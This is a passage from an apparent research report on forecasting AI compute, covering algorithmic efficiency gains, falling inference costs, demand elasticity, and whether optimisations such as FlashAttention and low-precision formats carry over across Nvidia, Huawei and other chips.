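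The data argument and the "Origin" result are compatible because they concern different measures of progress. In a forum discussion titled *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, an "Origin" coauthor stressed that the paper's framework measures loss on text, not performance on tests. Training on a million algebra problems may greatly improve a model's algebra while barely changing its loss on ordinary web pages.

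### Byrnes's five sources of progress

Steven Byrnes separates these effects in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which divides progress into five parts:

| Source of progress | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| The core learning algorithm | The Transformer, plus about 10× since 2018 |
| Methods that make long inputs practical | Important, but not quantified |
| Code tuned to particular hardware | Perhaps 20× over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
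| Better data, including distillation | Important, but not quantified |
| Reasoning, human feedback, tools and images | Not really a matter of efficiency |

Byrnes's estimate of a tenfold gain since 2018 works out to only about 30% a year, and critics think it is too low. One commenter counts more than 40 innovations, compared with the six that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and estimates that Muon alone gives a gain of about 2 times. Another argues that the experiments were too small to reveal gains that appear only in large models. Gundlach replied that the paper covers innovations only up to 2023. Byrnes originally proposed a gain of 3 to 5 times and raised it to 10 after such comments.

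Commenters also disputed Byrnes's last category. They argued that a small model with reinforcement learning can match a larger model without it, so researchers can express the improvement as compute saved. This objection is right for tasks that both models can do, but it works less well for tasks that no amount of pretraining would make practical, because there is no finite amount of compute to compare.

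The hardware category matters because its gains can be counted twice. Suppose a developer buys more chips, and the added communication between them lowers utilisation from 60% to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%. A forecast that already counts the new chips at 60% utilisation would count this recovery twice if it also included a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. By one commenter's figures, utilisation in large training runs between 2019 and 2025 ranged only from 30% to 55%, so it can explain little of the long-run gain.

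As a check, Byrnes divides nanochat's 600-fold fall in training cost over seven years into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from algorithms, 2.5 from tuning code and 8 from data. Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to 600, and other sets with the same product would fit equally well. If data contributed only a factor of 3, as Gundlach's range for data quality allows, the other three factors combined would have to be 2.7 times larger.

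These studies give yearly rates of about 1.6 to 2.1 times, slower than the 4 to 6 times that the previous section proposed for the frontier from comparisons of released models. Post-training could account for much of the gap. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training contributes a factor of 3 a year, but hasn't explained how it reached that figure. Multiplying 1.6 by 3 gives almost 5, but the combined rate is probably lower because gains tend to overlap. Unpublished methods and synthetic data would raise it. On balance, 4 times a year is a better central estimate for the frontier than 6.

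### How quickly gains spread between developers

Published algorithms spread fast. Muon first appeared in the speedrun in 2024, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were using it within about a year. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often come with detailed reports. A commenter on Byrnes's post lists more than a dozen techniques from the reports on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. Ideas can also be public without a paper. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the contest's later improvements had appeared only in its shared code.

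Private data spreads more slowly. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched the scores of two public model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter who raised this example saw it as evidence of hidden algorithmic skill, but Byrnes suggests that Gopher's data was better, since it included about 20 times as much text from books. Either way, DeepMind kept a tenfold efficiency advantage over these public projects for about two years, although neither project was trying to build the world's best model.

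Distillation weakens this protection, because a model's answers contain some of what it learned from private data. Epoch AI considers distillation one likely reason that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute.

Even a public method can favor large developers. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the efficiency gain from the Chinchilla correction is 1.2 times for a developer with 10^20 FLOP and about 18 times for one with 10^24. Large developers may also find such methods first. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Data filtering may be an exception, since it seems to help small models more.

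As described in the previous section, Microsoft nearly matched OpenAI's pretraining loss, which suggests that the lag in 2026 can be short. But Microsoft is wealthy and a longtime partner of OpenAI, so most followers would probably need longer.

Catch-up efficiency gives a rough estimate of how long followers take to catch up. If it is a factor of G per year, a follower with 1/R of the leader's compute takes log(R)/log(G) years. The table uses the previous section's range of 10 to 20 for G.

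| Follower's training compute | Lag if G is 10 | Lag if G is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the leader's | 6 months | 4 months |
| A tenth | 12 months | 9 months |
| A hundredth | 24 months | 18 months |

All these lags are measured from when the leader releases its model. If the leader first uses the model internally for several months, the true lag is longer by that amount. Followers also cannot begin to distill the model until they have access to its answers.

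## Measuring efficiency gains in inference

Developers train a model once but run it every time someone uses it, so the compute needed for inference grows with use. Better inference methods cut the compute needed for each answer, which might let a fixed supply of chips and power produce far more answers. Most estimates of this gain are based on falling prices, but prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or suppliers accept smaller profits.

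### What sets the cost of an answer

A language model answers in two stages. During prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel and store intermediate results, called keys and values, for each one. During decoding, the model generates one token at a time, reading the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens.

In both stages the chips do arithmetic and read data from memory. They can mostly do both at once, so the slower of the two determines how long the stage takes. Arithmetic is the limit during prefill, while memory traffic is usually the limit during decoding because the chips must read the model's parameters again for every new token. A larger model needs more arithmetic and more memory traffic.

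Operators answer many users together in a batch, so that each read of the model's parameters from memory serves all of them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the effect of batching for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. If each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, a batch of B users needs 1.5 × B milliseconds of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds of memory traffic.

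| Users in the batch | Arithmetic | Memory traffic | Output tokens per second | Relative cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 s | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 6.1 |
| 400 | 0.60 s | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 1.8 |
| 870 | 1.31 s | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,740 | 2.61 s | 1.74 s | 667,000 | 1.0 |

Above about 870 users, a larger batch saves nothing and makes every user wait longer. Real racks are slower than modeled. After comparing its model with hardware tests, Epoch AI cut its estimate of a rack's peak output by more than a third.

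Chips produce far fewer output tokens when inputs are long. By the same method, all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if each request had 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. Each output token therefore takes about 40 times as much chip time when the input is 16 times as long. This matters for AI agents that write software, which often work with very long inputs.

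The price also includes the supplier's margin. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half the price of its GPT models as gross profit, and that Kimi K2.6 sells for close to what it costs to run. GPT-5.5 is priced at 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, so on these guesses it costs only about 3.75 times as much to serve.

### The main ways of cutting the cost

A smaller model needs less arithmetic and less memory traffic for every token, and distillation can give it much of a larger model's ability. Google used distillation from Gemini 1.5 Pro to train the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. In a 2025 dataset from Epoch AI, the September 2024 version of Flash cost $0.13 per million tokens and scored 58% on a set of hard math problems, while the May 2024 version of Pro cost $2.19 and scored 41%. Flash's price was 17 times lower, although the newer model also benefited from four more months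 of research. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle outside the tests, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

Kimi K2.6 is a sparse, or mixture-of-experts, model. It uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, which cuts the arithmetic involving parameters 31-fold compared with a dense model of the same size. The cost falls by much less because the chips still have to store every parameter, and a large batch uses nearly all of them at each step. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that sparse models were often the cheapest open models at higher scores on a science test, while dense models were cheapest at the lowest scores.

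Lower-precision numbers take up less memory. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K2.6 occupies 500 gigabytes, compared with 2,000 at 16 bits. For the batch of 400 in the table, this cuts the time spent on memory traffic by a factor of about 3.4.

Keeping the keys and values in memory saves the model from reprocessing the whole text for each new token. Suppliers can also reuse them between requests that start with the same text, such as a long document or a codebase. Gundlach and colleagues note that suppliers typically charge about a tenth of the usual input price for these cached tokens. At that price, caching 80% of an agent's input cuts its input bill by 72%.

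Speculative decoding uses a small draft model to predict the next few tokens. The main model checks these predictions in a single pass and keeps those that match its own. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed for a given batch size but raises total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up prefill.

Forecasters shouldn't multiply these savings together. Larger batches, lower precision and speculative decoding all reduce memory traffic per token, and reducing it further gains nothing once arithmetic becomes the limit.

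Developers can also train models to reach an answer in fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold because OpenAI charges more per token for GPT-5.2. Counting only tokens would have overstated the saving, and comparing only prices per token would have made it look as if costs had risen.

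### From falling prices to efficiency

*The Price of Progress* shows how to separate efficiency from the other causes of falling prices. Gundlach and colleagues collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark. They then fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years, and the logit transformation of the score accounts for the fact that scores can't exceed 100%. The equation estimates how the price changes over time at a fixed score. For example, a β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

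The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. To reduce the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues then looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can host these, so competition should push their prices close to cost. Finally, they divided by 1.43 to remove the yearly fall in hardware prices. The brackets show 90% intervals.

| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond (science) | OTIS Mock AIME (math) |
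|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) |
| Open-weight, without hardware gains | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, prices across all models fell by an estimated factor of 4.7 a year, but the interval of 0.7 to 32 includes 1, which would mean no fall.

The hardware adjustment looks slightly wrong, but the error makes little difference. The adjustment's source found that performance per dollar rose 30% a year, so the gain should be divided by 1.30, which leaves 3.6 times a year. Using Epoch AI's newer estimate of 49% a year since 2023 would mean dividing by 1.49, which leaves 3.1 times a year.

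The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the hardware-adjusted gain was 1.9 times a year in math, and there was no gain in science (0.85 times). They suggest that many of these models are built for other goals, such as speed. But their main sample leaves out models that did not improve on earlier ones, which may exaggerate the trend. The figure of 3 therefore applies to buyers who always switch to the best offer.

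They also compare their result with an experiment on energy use, which found a 3.1-fold gain after excluding the effect of hardware improvements. That experiment covered 2023 to 2025, so if the gain took two years, it was only about 1.8-fold a year.

Much of the gain probably comes from better training. If developers follow the Chinchilla rule and can match an old result with a tenth of the training compute, they can use a model about 3.2 times smaller (the square root of 10), which costs about 3.2 times less to run. Catch-up efficiency of 10 times a year could therefore explain the whole threefold gain. Multiplying the two rates in a forecast would count the same research twice.

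### Why published rates range from no fall to 900-fold

Epoch AI's 2025 study tracked the lowest price per token at which any model matched an earlier model's score on a benchmark. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 40 a year.

Both ends of the range come from short periods. The 900 figure is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens in seven months. Epoch AI calculated the yearly rate from four prices. The 9 figure is for matching an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on a simple coding test over 18 months. Epoch AI now considers this study weak evidence because it doesn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use and is unusually vulnerable to models trained for the tests.

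*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) avoids the first problem by measuring the cost per question. It reports that this cost fell 13-fold each year across five benchmarks. The yearly fall was 7- to 10-fold for games and puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for math. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that costs fell faster on tests without randomized elements, which are easier to train for. Some of the measured fall is therefore probably not real progress.

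The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. The initial rate is 75-fold a year, which slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. If the quarterly rate slows steadily between those points, the cost falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first supplier can briefly charge a premium, so part of the early fall would come from shrinking margins.

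Suppliers can also cut prices without releasing a new model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reduced the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Roodman and Bye's most striking example is a 725-fold fall in under 18 months between OpenAI's o3 and this model. If they used the reduced price, the cut accounts for up to a factor of five of that fall. OpenAI may have found cheaper ways to run the model, but we can't tell from the price alone.

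Other studies measure cost differently. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) measures the expected cost of a correct answer. If a model costs one cent per attempt and succeeds half the time, a correct answer costs two cents on average. This cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one math test and 3.2-fold a year on a harder one. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices from across the market, including those of many models that were not the cheapest of their quality.

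| Study | What it measures | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest price per token for a fixed score | 9–900× |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest cost per question for a fixed score | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5–12× |
| Erol and colleagues | Cost per correct answer | 3–25× |
| Zhu | Price per token, adjusted for quality | 2.1× |
| Zhu | Price per token of the same model | 1.1× |
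| Zhu | Price per completed task | No fall |

The last three rows come from the same market in 2025 and 2026. Suppliers rarely cut the price of an existing model, so most of the fall in quality-adjusted prices comes from better models at similar prices. Buyers who moved to reasoning models used so many more tokens that each task cost as much as before. Zhu also found that removing tests with signs of contamination changed the quality-adjusted trend by a factor of about 1.6 a year but hardly changed the ranking of models.

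A forecaster estimating the compute a fixed task will need should start from the cost per task and remove the effects of hardware and margins. Comparing all models with open ones in *The Price of Progress* suggests that margins and competition contributed a factor of 1.2 to 2.5 a year to the fall in cost. Dividing Roodman and Bye's factor of 13 a year by that range, and by 1.49 for hardware, leaves about 3.5 to 7.6. Gundlach and colleagues' figure is lower, and the energy experiment's is lower still. For tasks that models can already do, a factor of 3 a year is a reasonable central estimate, with a range of 1.5 to 7.

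### Rising costs at the frontier

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell. Newer models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. If each unit of inference becomes ten times cheaper but the best result needs a hundred times as many units, that result costs ten times as much. The trend is uncertain because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models.

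Higher spending also explains some of the progress on benchmarks. Among the models with the best combinations of price and score, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast after Gundlach and colleagues controlled for cost. The effect was smaller on math and software benchmarks.

Costs have risen partly because agents are doing harder tasks. An agent that spends $50 on a task may still be cheap if a person would need a week to do it. Redwood Research found that, even excluding runs that were expensive compared with human labor, the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every three months. So higher spending per task does not fully explain the progress, but users who take on longer tasks will still need more compute.

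### Token volumes, spending and shortages in 2026

AI use has grown faster than the number of chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all suppliers. It estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year.

Suppliers can't process more tokens than their chips allow, so something besides chip growth must explain the difference. Dividing 10 by 3.4 gives a factor of about 3 a year, close to the efficiency estimate above. This check is rough, because suppliers may also have moved chips from training to inference or left fewer of them idle, and many of the extra tokens may be cached input, which takes little compute to process.

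Anthropic also spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include training, so they don't measure the growth of inference alone.

Suppliers still ran short of compute. Weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, quadrupled between January and March 2026, according to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*. Anthropic reduced users' quotas at busy times. Super Data Science Podcast's *Tokenmaxxing vs AI Hardware Bottlenecks* reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new users for its video generator Sora to free up chips, and that GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to its coding assistant Copilot.

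The shortage depends heavily on the type of work. Epoch AI calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as much as staff at Meta or Apple, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could supply 6 billion a second with inputs of 25,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the world had plenty of capacity for short questions but possibly not enough for agents with long inputs.

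### When cheaper use raises total use

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal use, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* argues that the same could happen with inference. It estimates that the cost of a given level of ability fell about 30-fold in a year.

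The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If the price falls by a factor of p and the elasticity is ε, use grows by a factor of p^ε. If each task also needs only 1/e as much compute, total compute changes by a factor of p^ε/e. When the price falls only because of efficiency gains, p equals e, and total compute rises if ε is above 1.

Inference prices have fallen faster than efficiency has improved. Cheaper hardware and smaller margins encourage people to use AI more without reducing the FLOP needed per task. The table compares a threefold price fall that comes entirely from efficiency with a tenfold fall in which efficiency contributes a factor of three.

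| Elasticity | Total compute after a 3× price fall | Total compute after a 10× price fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4× | 0.6× |
| 0.5 | 0.6× | 1.1× |
| 1 | 1.0× | 3.3× |
| 1.5 | 1.7× | 10.5× |

With the tenfold price fall, total compute rises if the elasticity is above about 0.48, so cheaper inference can increase the need for chips even if demand isn't very sensitive to price.

The 2026 data aren't enough to determine the elasticity. Use grew while prices fell, but models also became more useful and more people tried them, so use would probably have grown even at constant prices. The data do show that total demand grew faster than efficiency.

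Demand for inference may not rise enough to offset efficiency gains if people run out of uses for it. A company that uses a model to sort a million emails a day has no reason to sort them twice, so a threefold efficiency gain cuts its compute by two-thirds unless it finds other work for the model. Agents make running out of uses less likely in the near term, because they can use extra tokens to work on longer projects and do more checking.

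Cheaper inference could also fail to raise demand if inference is a small part of the total cost. Suppose a task costs $10 in inference and $90 in human review. A tenfold fall in the price of inference reduces the total by only 9%, which gives the customer little reason to order more. Flat monthly subscriptions also weaken the response because the user's price doesn't fall with the price of inference, although suppliers may raise usage limits.

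Users might also settle for small models. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that, by Epoch AI's upper-bound estimate, nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon be running if they all used cheap models. If cheap models became good enough for most work, existing chips could do much more of it. So far, many customers have spent their savings on better models instead.

While every chip is busy, greater efficiency doesn't change how much compute is running. It lets the same chips do more work, and demand determines what customers will pay to rent them. The 30% rise in H100 rental prices in 2026 suggests that demand was growing faster than chip supply and efficiency combined. Forecasters should therefore not reduce expected orders for chips and power just because inference is becoming more efficient. A sustained fall in rental prices while token prices also kept falling would be a good reason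 to reconsider, especially if rental prices fell for new chips as well as old ones.

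## Checking whether efficiency gains carry over to other hardware

Researchers measure efficiency gains on the chips they have, but a forecast for 2028 depends on chips that developers haven't used yet. Better training data should help on any chip, but code tuned for one chip may run badly on the next, or not at all. Some methods also need features that older chips lack.

| Kind of gain | Examples | On a newer chip | On an older chip |
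|---|---|---|---|
| Less arithmetic | Better data, better optimizers, a better choice of model size | Carries over | Carries over |
| Higher utilisation | Hand-tuned code for one chip design | Engineers have to redo much of the work | Little or no benefit |
| A hardware feature | 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, large groups of linked chips | Carries over if the chip keeps the feature | Mostly unavailable |

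### Gains from doing less arithmetic

Suppose better data cuts a training run from 3×10^24 FLOP to 10^24. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would finish in 2.9 days instead of 8.8, and 10,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s in 1.3 days instead of 3.9. The gain is threefold on both.

Efficiency gains from new algorithms are less certain to carry over, because some operations take much longer than others. AI chips have special units for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's arithmetic. Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, calculates that any other operation takes 16 times as long on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Suppose a method halves the matrix arithmetic but adds other operations equal to 5% of the original total. It needs 45% fewer operations, but if the chip does the two kinds of work one after the other, it takes 30% longer (0.5 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.3). The ratio differs between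 chips, so the same method could save time on one and add time on another.

Efficiency gains from better data are the safest to extrapolate to other hardware, because better data doesn't change which operations the chip performs. Patel and Han find that most of the pretraining gain comes from data, which supports extending the trend to new hardware.

### FlashAttention on three generations of chips

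A kernel is a small program that runs one step of a model's computation on a chip. One of the most important kernels computes attention, the step in which a Transformer weighs each token against the others. The chip multiplies two matrices to get a score for each pair of tokens, uses exponentials to turn the scores into weights, and then performs a second matrix multiplication.

Older code wrote all the attention scores to the chip's main memory and read them back. FlashAttention, published in 2022, works through the scores in small tiles that fit in fast memory on the processor. It gives the same answer two to four times as fast. Its developers have since rewritten it for each new Nvidia generation. The table shows the best results with 16-bit numbers from Dao, *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) and *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues).

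| Version | Chip | Trillion operations a second | Share of the chip's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | A100 | – | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | about 230 | up to 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | about 350 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-3 | B200 | Does not run | – |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |

The H100's peak speed is 3.2 times the A100's, but FlashAttention-2 ran only about 1.5 times as fast on it. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to FlashAttention-2 not using H100-specific instructions and partly to it running its steps in sequence. The H100 can move data, multiply matrices and compute exponentials at the same time. FlashAttention-3 used this ability and recovered the lost speed, but it came out in July 2024, more than a year and a half after the H100.

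The next change of chip was more abrupt. PyTorch's developers explain that FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on the B200 because it uses a matrix multiplication instruction that Nvidia replaced. The B200 also does matrix work twice as fast as the H100 but exponentials no faster. For a typical tile, this cuts the matrix work from 2,048 clock cycles to 1,024, the same as the exponentials, which become a bottleneck. Zadouri and colleagues got around this by approximating some of the exponentials on other units. Nvidia then doubled the speed of exponentials in the B300, which makes the workaround less useful.

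The ideas carry over to other hardware better than the code does. Like FlashAttention-3, FlashAttention-4 computes exponentials for one tile while multiplying matrices for another. *FlashAttention-4* says that its new way of ordering the work suits any GPU, and its developers have added it to FlashAttention-3. Nvidia has also built many of the techniques into its library, which now runs about as fast as FlashAttention-4.

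Between the A100 and the B200, the best attention speed rose 7.1-fold and peak chip speed rose 7.2-fold, so the rewrites of FlashAttention kept utilisation roughly constant. A forecaster who multiplied the growth in chip speed by the gain from each new version would count much of the improvement twice.

There is also little left to gain on the B200. Existing code reaches 71% of peak, so perfect code would be only 1.4 times as fast. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) improved on FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3%, and one of its four main cases became slightly slower.

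Tuning can fail to carry over even within one generation. The B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell family, which also includes consumer graphics chips. *MpFA* (2026) notes that attention kernels written for the consumer chips can't make full use of the data center ones. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) compares two data center versions, one with 152 active processing units and one with 148. A kernel that splits its work into 152 equal pieces needs a second, nearly empty round on the version with 148 units. Recompiling the kernel fixes this once someone has noticed the problem.

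### Number formats

Chips can do more operations a second when each number has fewer bits. Shah and colleagues list the formats Nvidia has added: 16-bit FP16 in 2017, the more stable 16-bit BF16 in 2020, 8-bit FP8 with the H100 and 4-bit FP4 with Blackwell. Each halving of the number of bits can double the speed of matrix multiplication, but only on chips with circuits for the smaller format. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that FlashAttention-3's gains from FP8 are unavailable on the A100 and older chips.

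Older chips can benefit from storing numbers in fewer bits. Tom's Hardware's *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build* describes a hobbyist who runs a version of Kimi K3, compressed to 865 gigabytes, on a machine with two graphics cards from 2020. Almost half of the model is kept in ordinary memory and the rest in slower Optane memory. The cards have no circuits for FP8 or FP4, and the machine produces only about three tokens a second. But at 16 bits per parameter, the model would need more than six times as much memory.

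Developers take years to adopt a new numeric format for training. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* finds that FP16 and BF16 each took about three years to reach half of new models and became the default within five. It projects that FP8 could be standard by around 2028, at least five years after the H100 came out.

One reason for the delay is that small formats can't represent very large or very small numbers. According to *the state of fp8 training* (2025), the largest value in the more precise version of FP8 is 448, compared with about 3×10^38 in BF16. Training code therefore has to keep rescaling numbers to fit. The translation company DeepL used an Nvidia library to do this when it moved its training from BF16 to FP8, but the earliest FP8 users had few such tools.

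H100-equivalents count 8-bit operations, so a developer who trains in 16 bits gets at most half of the listed speed. Switching to FP8 can at most double the training compute from each H100-equivalent, and only once. Spread over four years, that is a gain of at most 19% a year.

The real gain from lower precision is usually smaller than the theoretical gain, because only part of the work gets faster. FlashAttention-3 is about 1.6 times as fast in FP8 as in 16 bits, partly because the exponentials take just as long. The problem is worse with 4-bit numbers. On the B200, FP4 should make matrix multiplication four times as fast as with 16-bit numbers. *Attn-QAT* (2026) found that slow exponentials kept attention from benefiting, and that only a mixture of 4-bit and higher-precision steps gave any speedup. It predicts about a twofold gain on Nvidia's next generation, Rubin.

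By November 2026, *FLAMIA* (2026) had produced 4-bit and 8-bit attention kernels for training on the B200 and B300. But working kernels are only an early step, and Epoch AI notes that keeping training stable at 4 bits is still difficult. If FP4 spreads as slowly as earlier formats, it probably won't be the default for training before about 2030.

### DeepSeek's design for the H800

Sparse expert models combine efficiency gains that carry over to other hardware with workarounds for particular chips. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) describes both. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the arithmetic about 18-fold compared with using all of them. Each sparse layer contains 256 specialised parts, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token.

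DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. The model's experts were spread across many servers with eight chips each, so every token's data had to travel to the chips that held its eight experts. Links within a server were about three times as fast as links between servers. DeepSeek therefore let each token use experts on no more than four servers, which halved the worst-case number of slow transfers. It also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, or about 15%, for managing communication.

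The saving in arithmetic should carry over to any chip with enough memory, but the four-server limit is useful only where links between servers are slow. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems join 72 Blackwell chips with fast links, so a developer designing a model for them can choose experts more freely.

Linking chips this way can matter more than making each one faster. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing, cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the B200 was 4.4 times as fast in a 72-chip rack as outside one. Newer models will probably benefit even more, because many are sparser. Kimi K3, for example, has 896 experts and uses about 1/27 of its parameters for each token.

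### Moving DeepSeek's models to Huawei chips

Huawei's chips are a harder test because they use different software and support different number formats. A 2025 Huawei paper describes running DeepSeek's R1 model on CloudMatrix384, a system that links 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips. The 910C has no FP8 circuits, so Huawei's engineers converted the model to 8-bit integers and wrote new kernels. Each chip generated about 1,940 tokens a second, compared with the average of about 1,850 that DeepSeek reported for each H800 in its own service. The conditions were different, but the comparison suggests that a sparse model can run well on unfamiliar hardware after enough engineering.

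Training was harder. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers helping on site, and could not complete a successful run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. A training run can keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, so one unreliable link or kernel can stop all of them, whereas an inference service can send a request to another machine if one fails.

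Both accounts are more than a year old, and Huawei's software has probably improved since. Production limits still matter more for total Chinese compute. But a forecaster who converts Ascend chips into H100-equivalents should expect them to be worth less for training than for inference.

### Speeding up chips that are already installed

Software can also make existing chips faster. SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark that repeatedly tests the same chips with new software. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) write in *InferenceMAX* that new hardware brings a jump in performance each year, and that software adds further gains continuously.

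| Chip | Software change | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | FlashAttention to FlashAttention-2, 2022–2023 | About 2×, attention only |
| H100 | FlashAttention-2 to FlashAttention-3, 2023–2024 | 1.5–2×, attention only |
| B200 | FlashAttention-4 to Stashuk and colleagues' version, 2026 | 1.07×, attention only |
| H100 | One year of updates, 2023–2024 | 1.27×, a whole training test |
| AMD MI355X | Three months of updates, February–May 2026 | 19×, inference |

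The training result comes from Nvidia's entries in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, where 512 H100s trained a model of GPT-3's size. The gain is much smaller than the gains for attention because attention is only part of the work of training. If attention takes 30% of the training time and becomes twice as fast, the whole run becomes only 1.18 times as fast.

Wing reports that AMD's MI355X went from 192 tokens a second to 3,660. This result is unusual because most of the gain came from fixing software that had left the chip nearly idle, so it can't be repeated. The result does show that a newly installed chip may provide only a small part of its eventual capacity.

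A reasonable estimate is that software makes training on a mature Nvidia chip 1.1 to 1.3 times as efficient each year. This is useful because an update can reach every installed chip at once. If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5 times a year, a 1.27-fold gain on all of it equals about three months of growth. But utilisation can't exceed 100%, so the gains shrink as the software matures.

### The hardware lottery

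The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had worked out the key training method by the 1980s, but the processors of the time ran it slowly. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics chips, a type of chip originally developed for video games.

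If Hooker is right, some of the measured efficiency gains are specific to one type of chip. Most of a Transformer's computation is large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do efficiently, while the older LSTMs have to process tokens one after another. Researchers with GPUs therefore had much more reason to spend years improving Transformers than improving the alternatives.

A change in hardware could make existing methods less valuable. Chips such as Groq's store models in fast memory on the processor and don't use HBM. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* says Groq's chip can move 150 terabytes of data a second, while SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 8 for the B200. Large batches and speculative decoding mainly save memory traffic, so they should help less on a chip with memory this fast. Methods that researchers rejected for needing too much memory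 traffic might become practical.

However, chip designers also adapt to popular models. Nvidia sped up exponentials in the B300, which removes a bottleneck in Transformers, and its low-precision formats and large racks suit the models that developers already use. This adaptation means current methods will probably keep working on mainstream chips for the next two or three years, and it makes it harder for a different kind of model to compete. The hardware lottery is therefore a bigger concern for a ten-year forecast than for one that ends in 2028.

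### Why arithmetic speed understates new chips for inference

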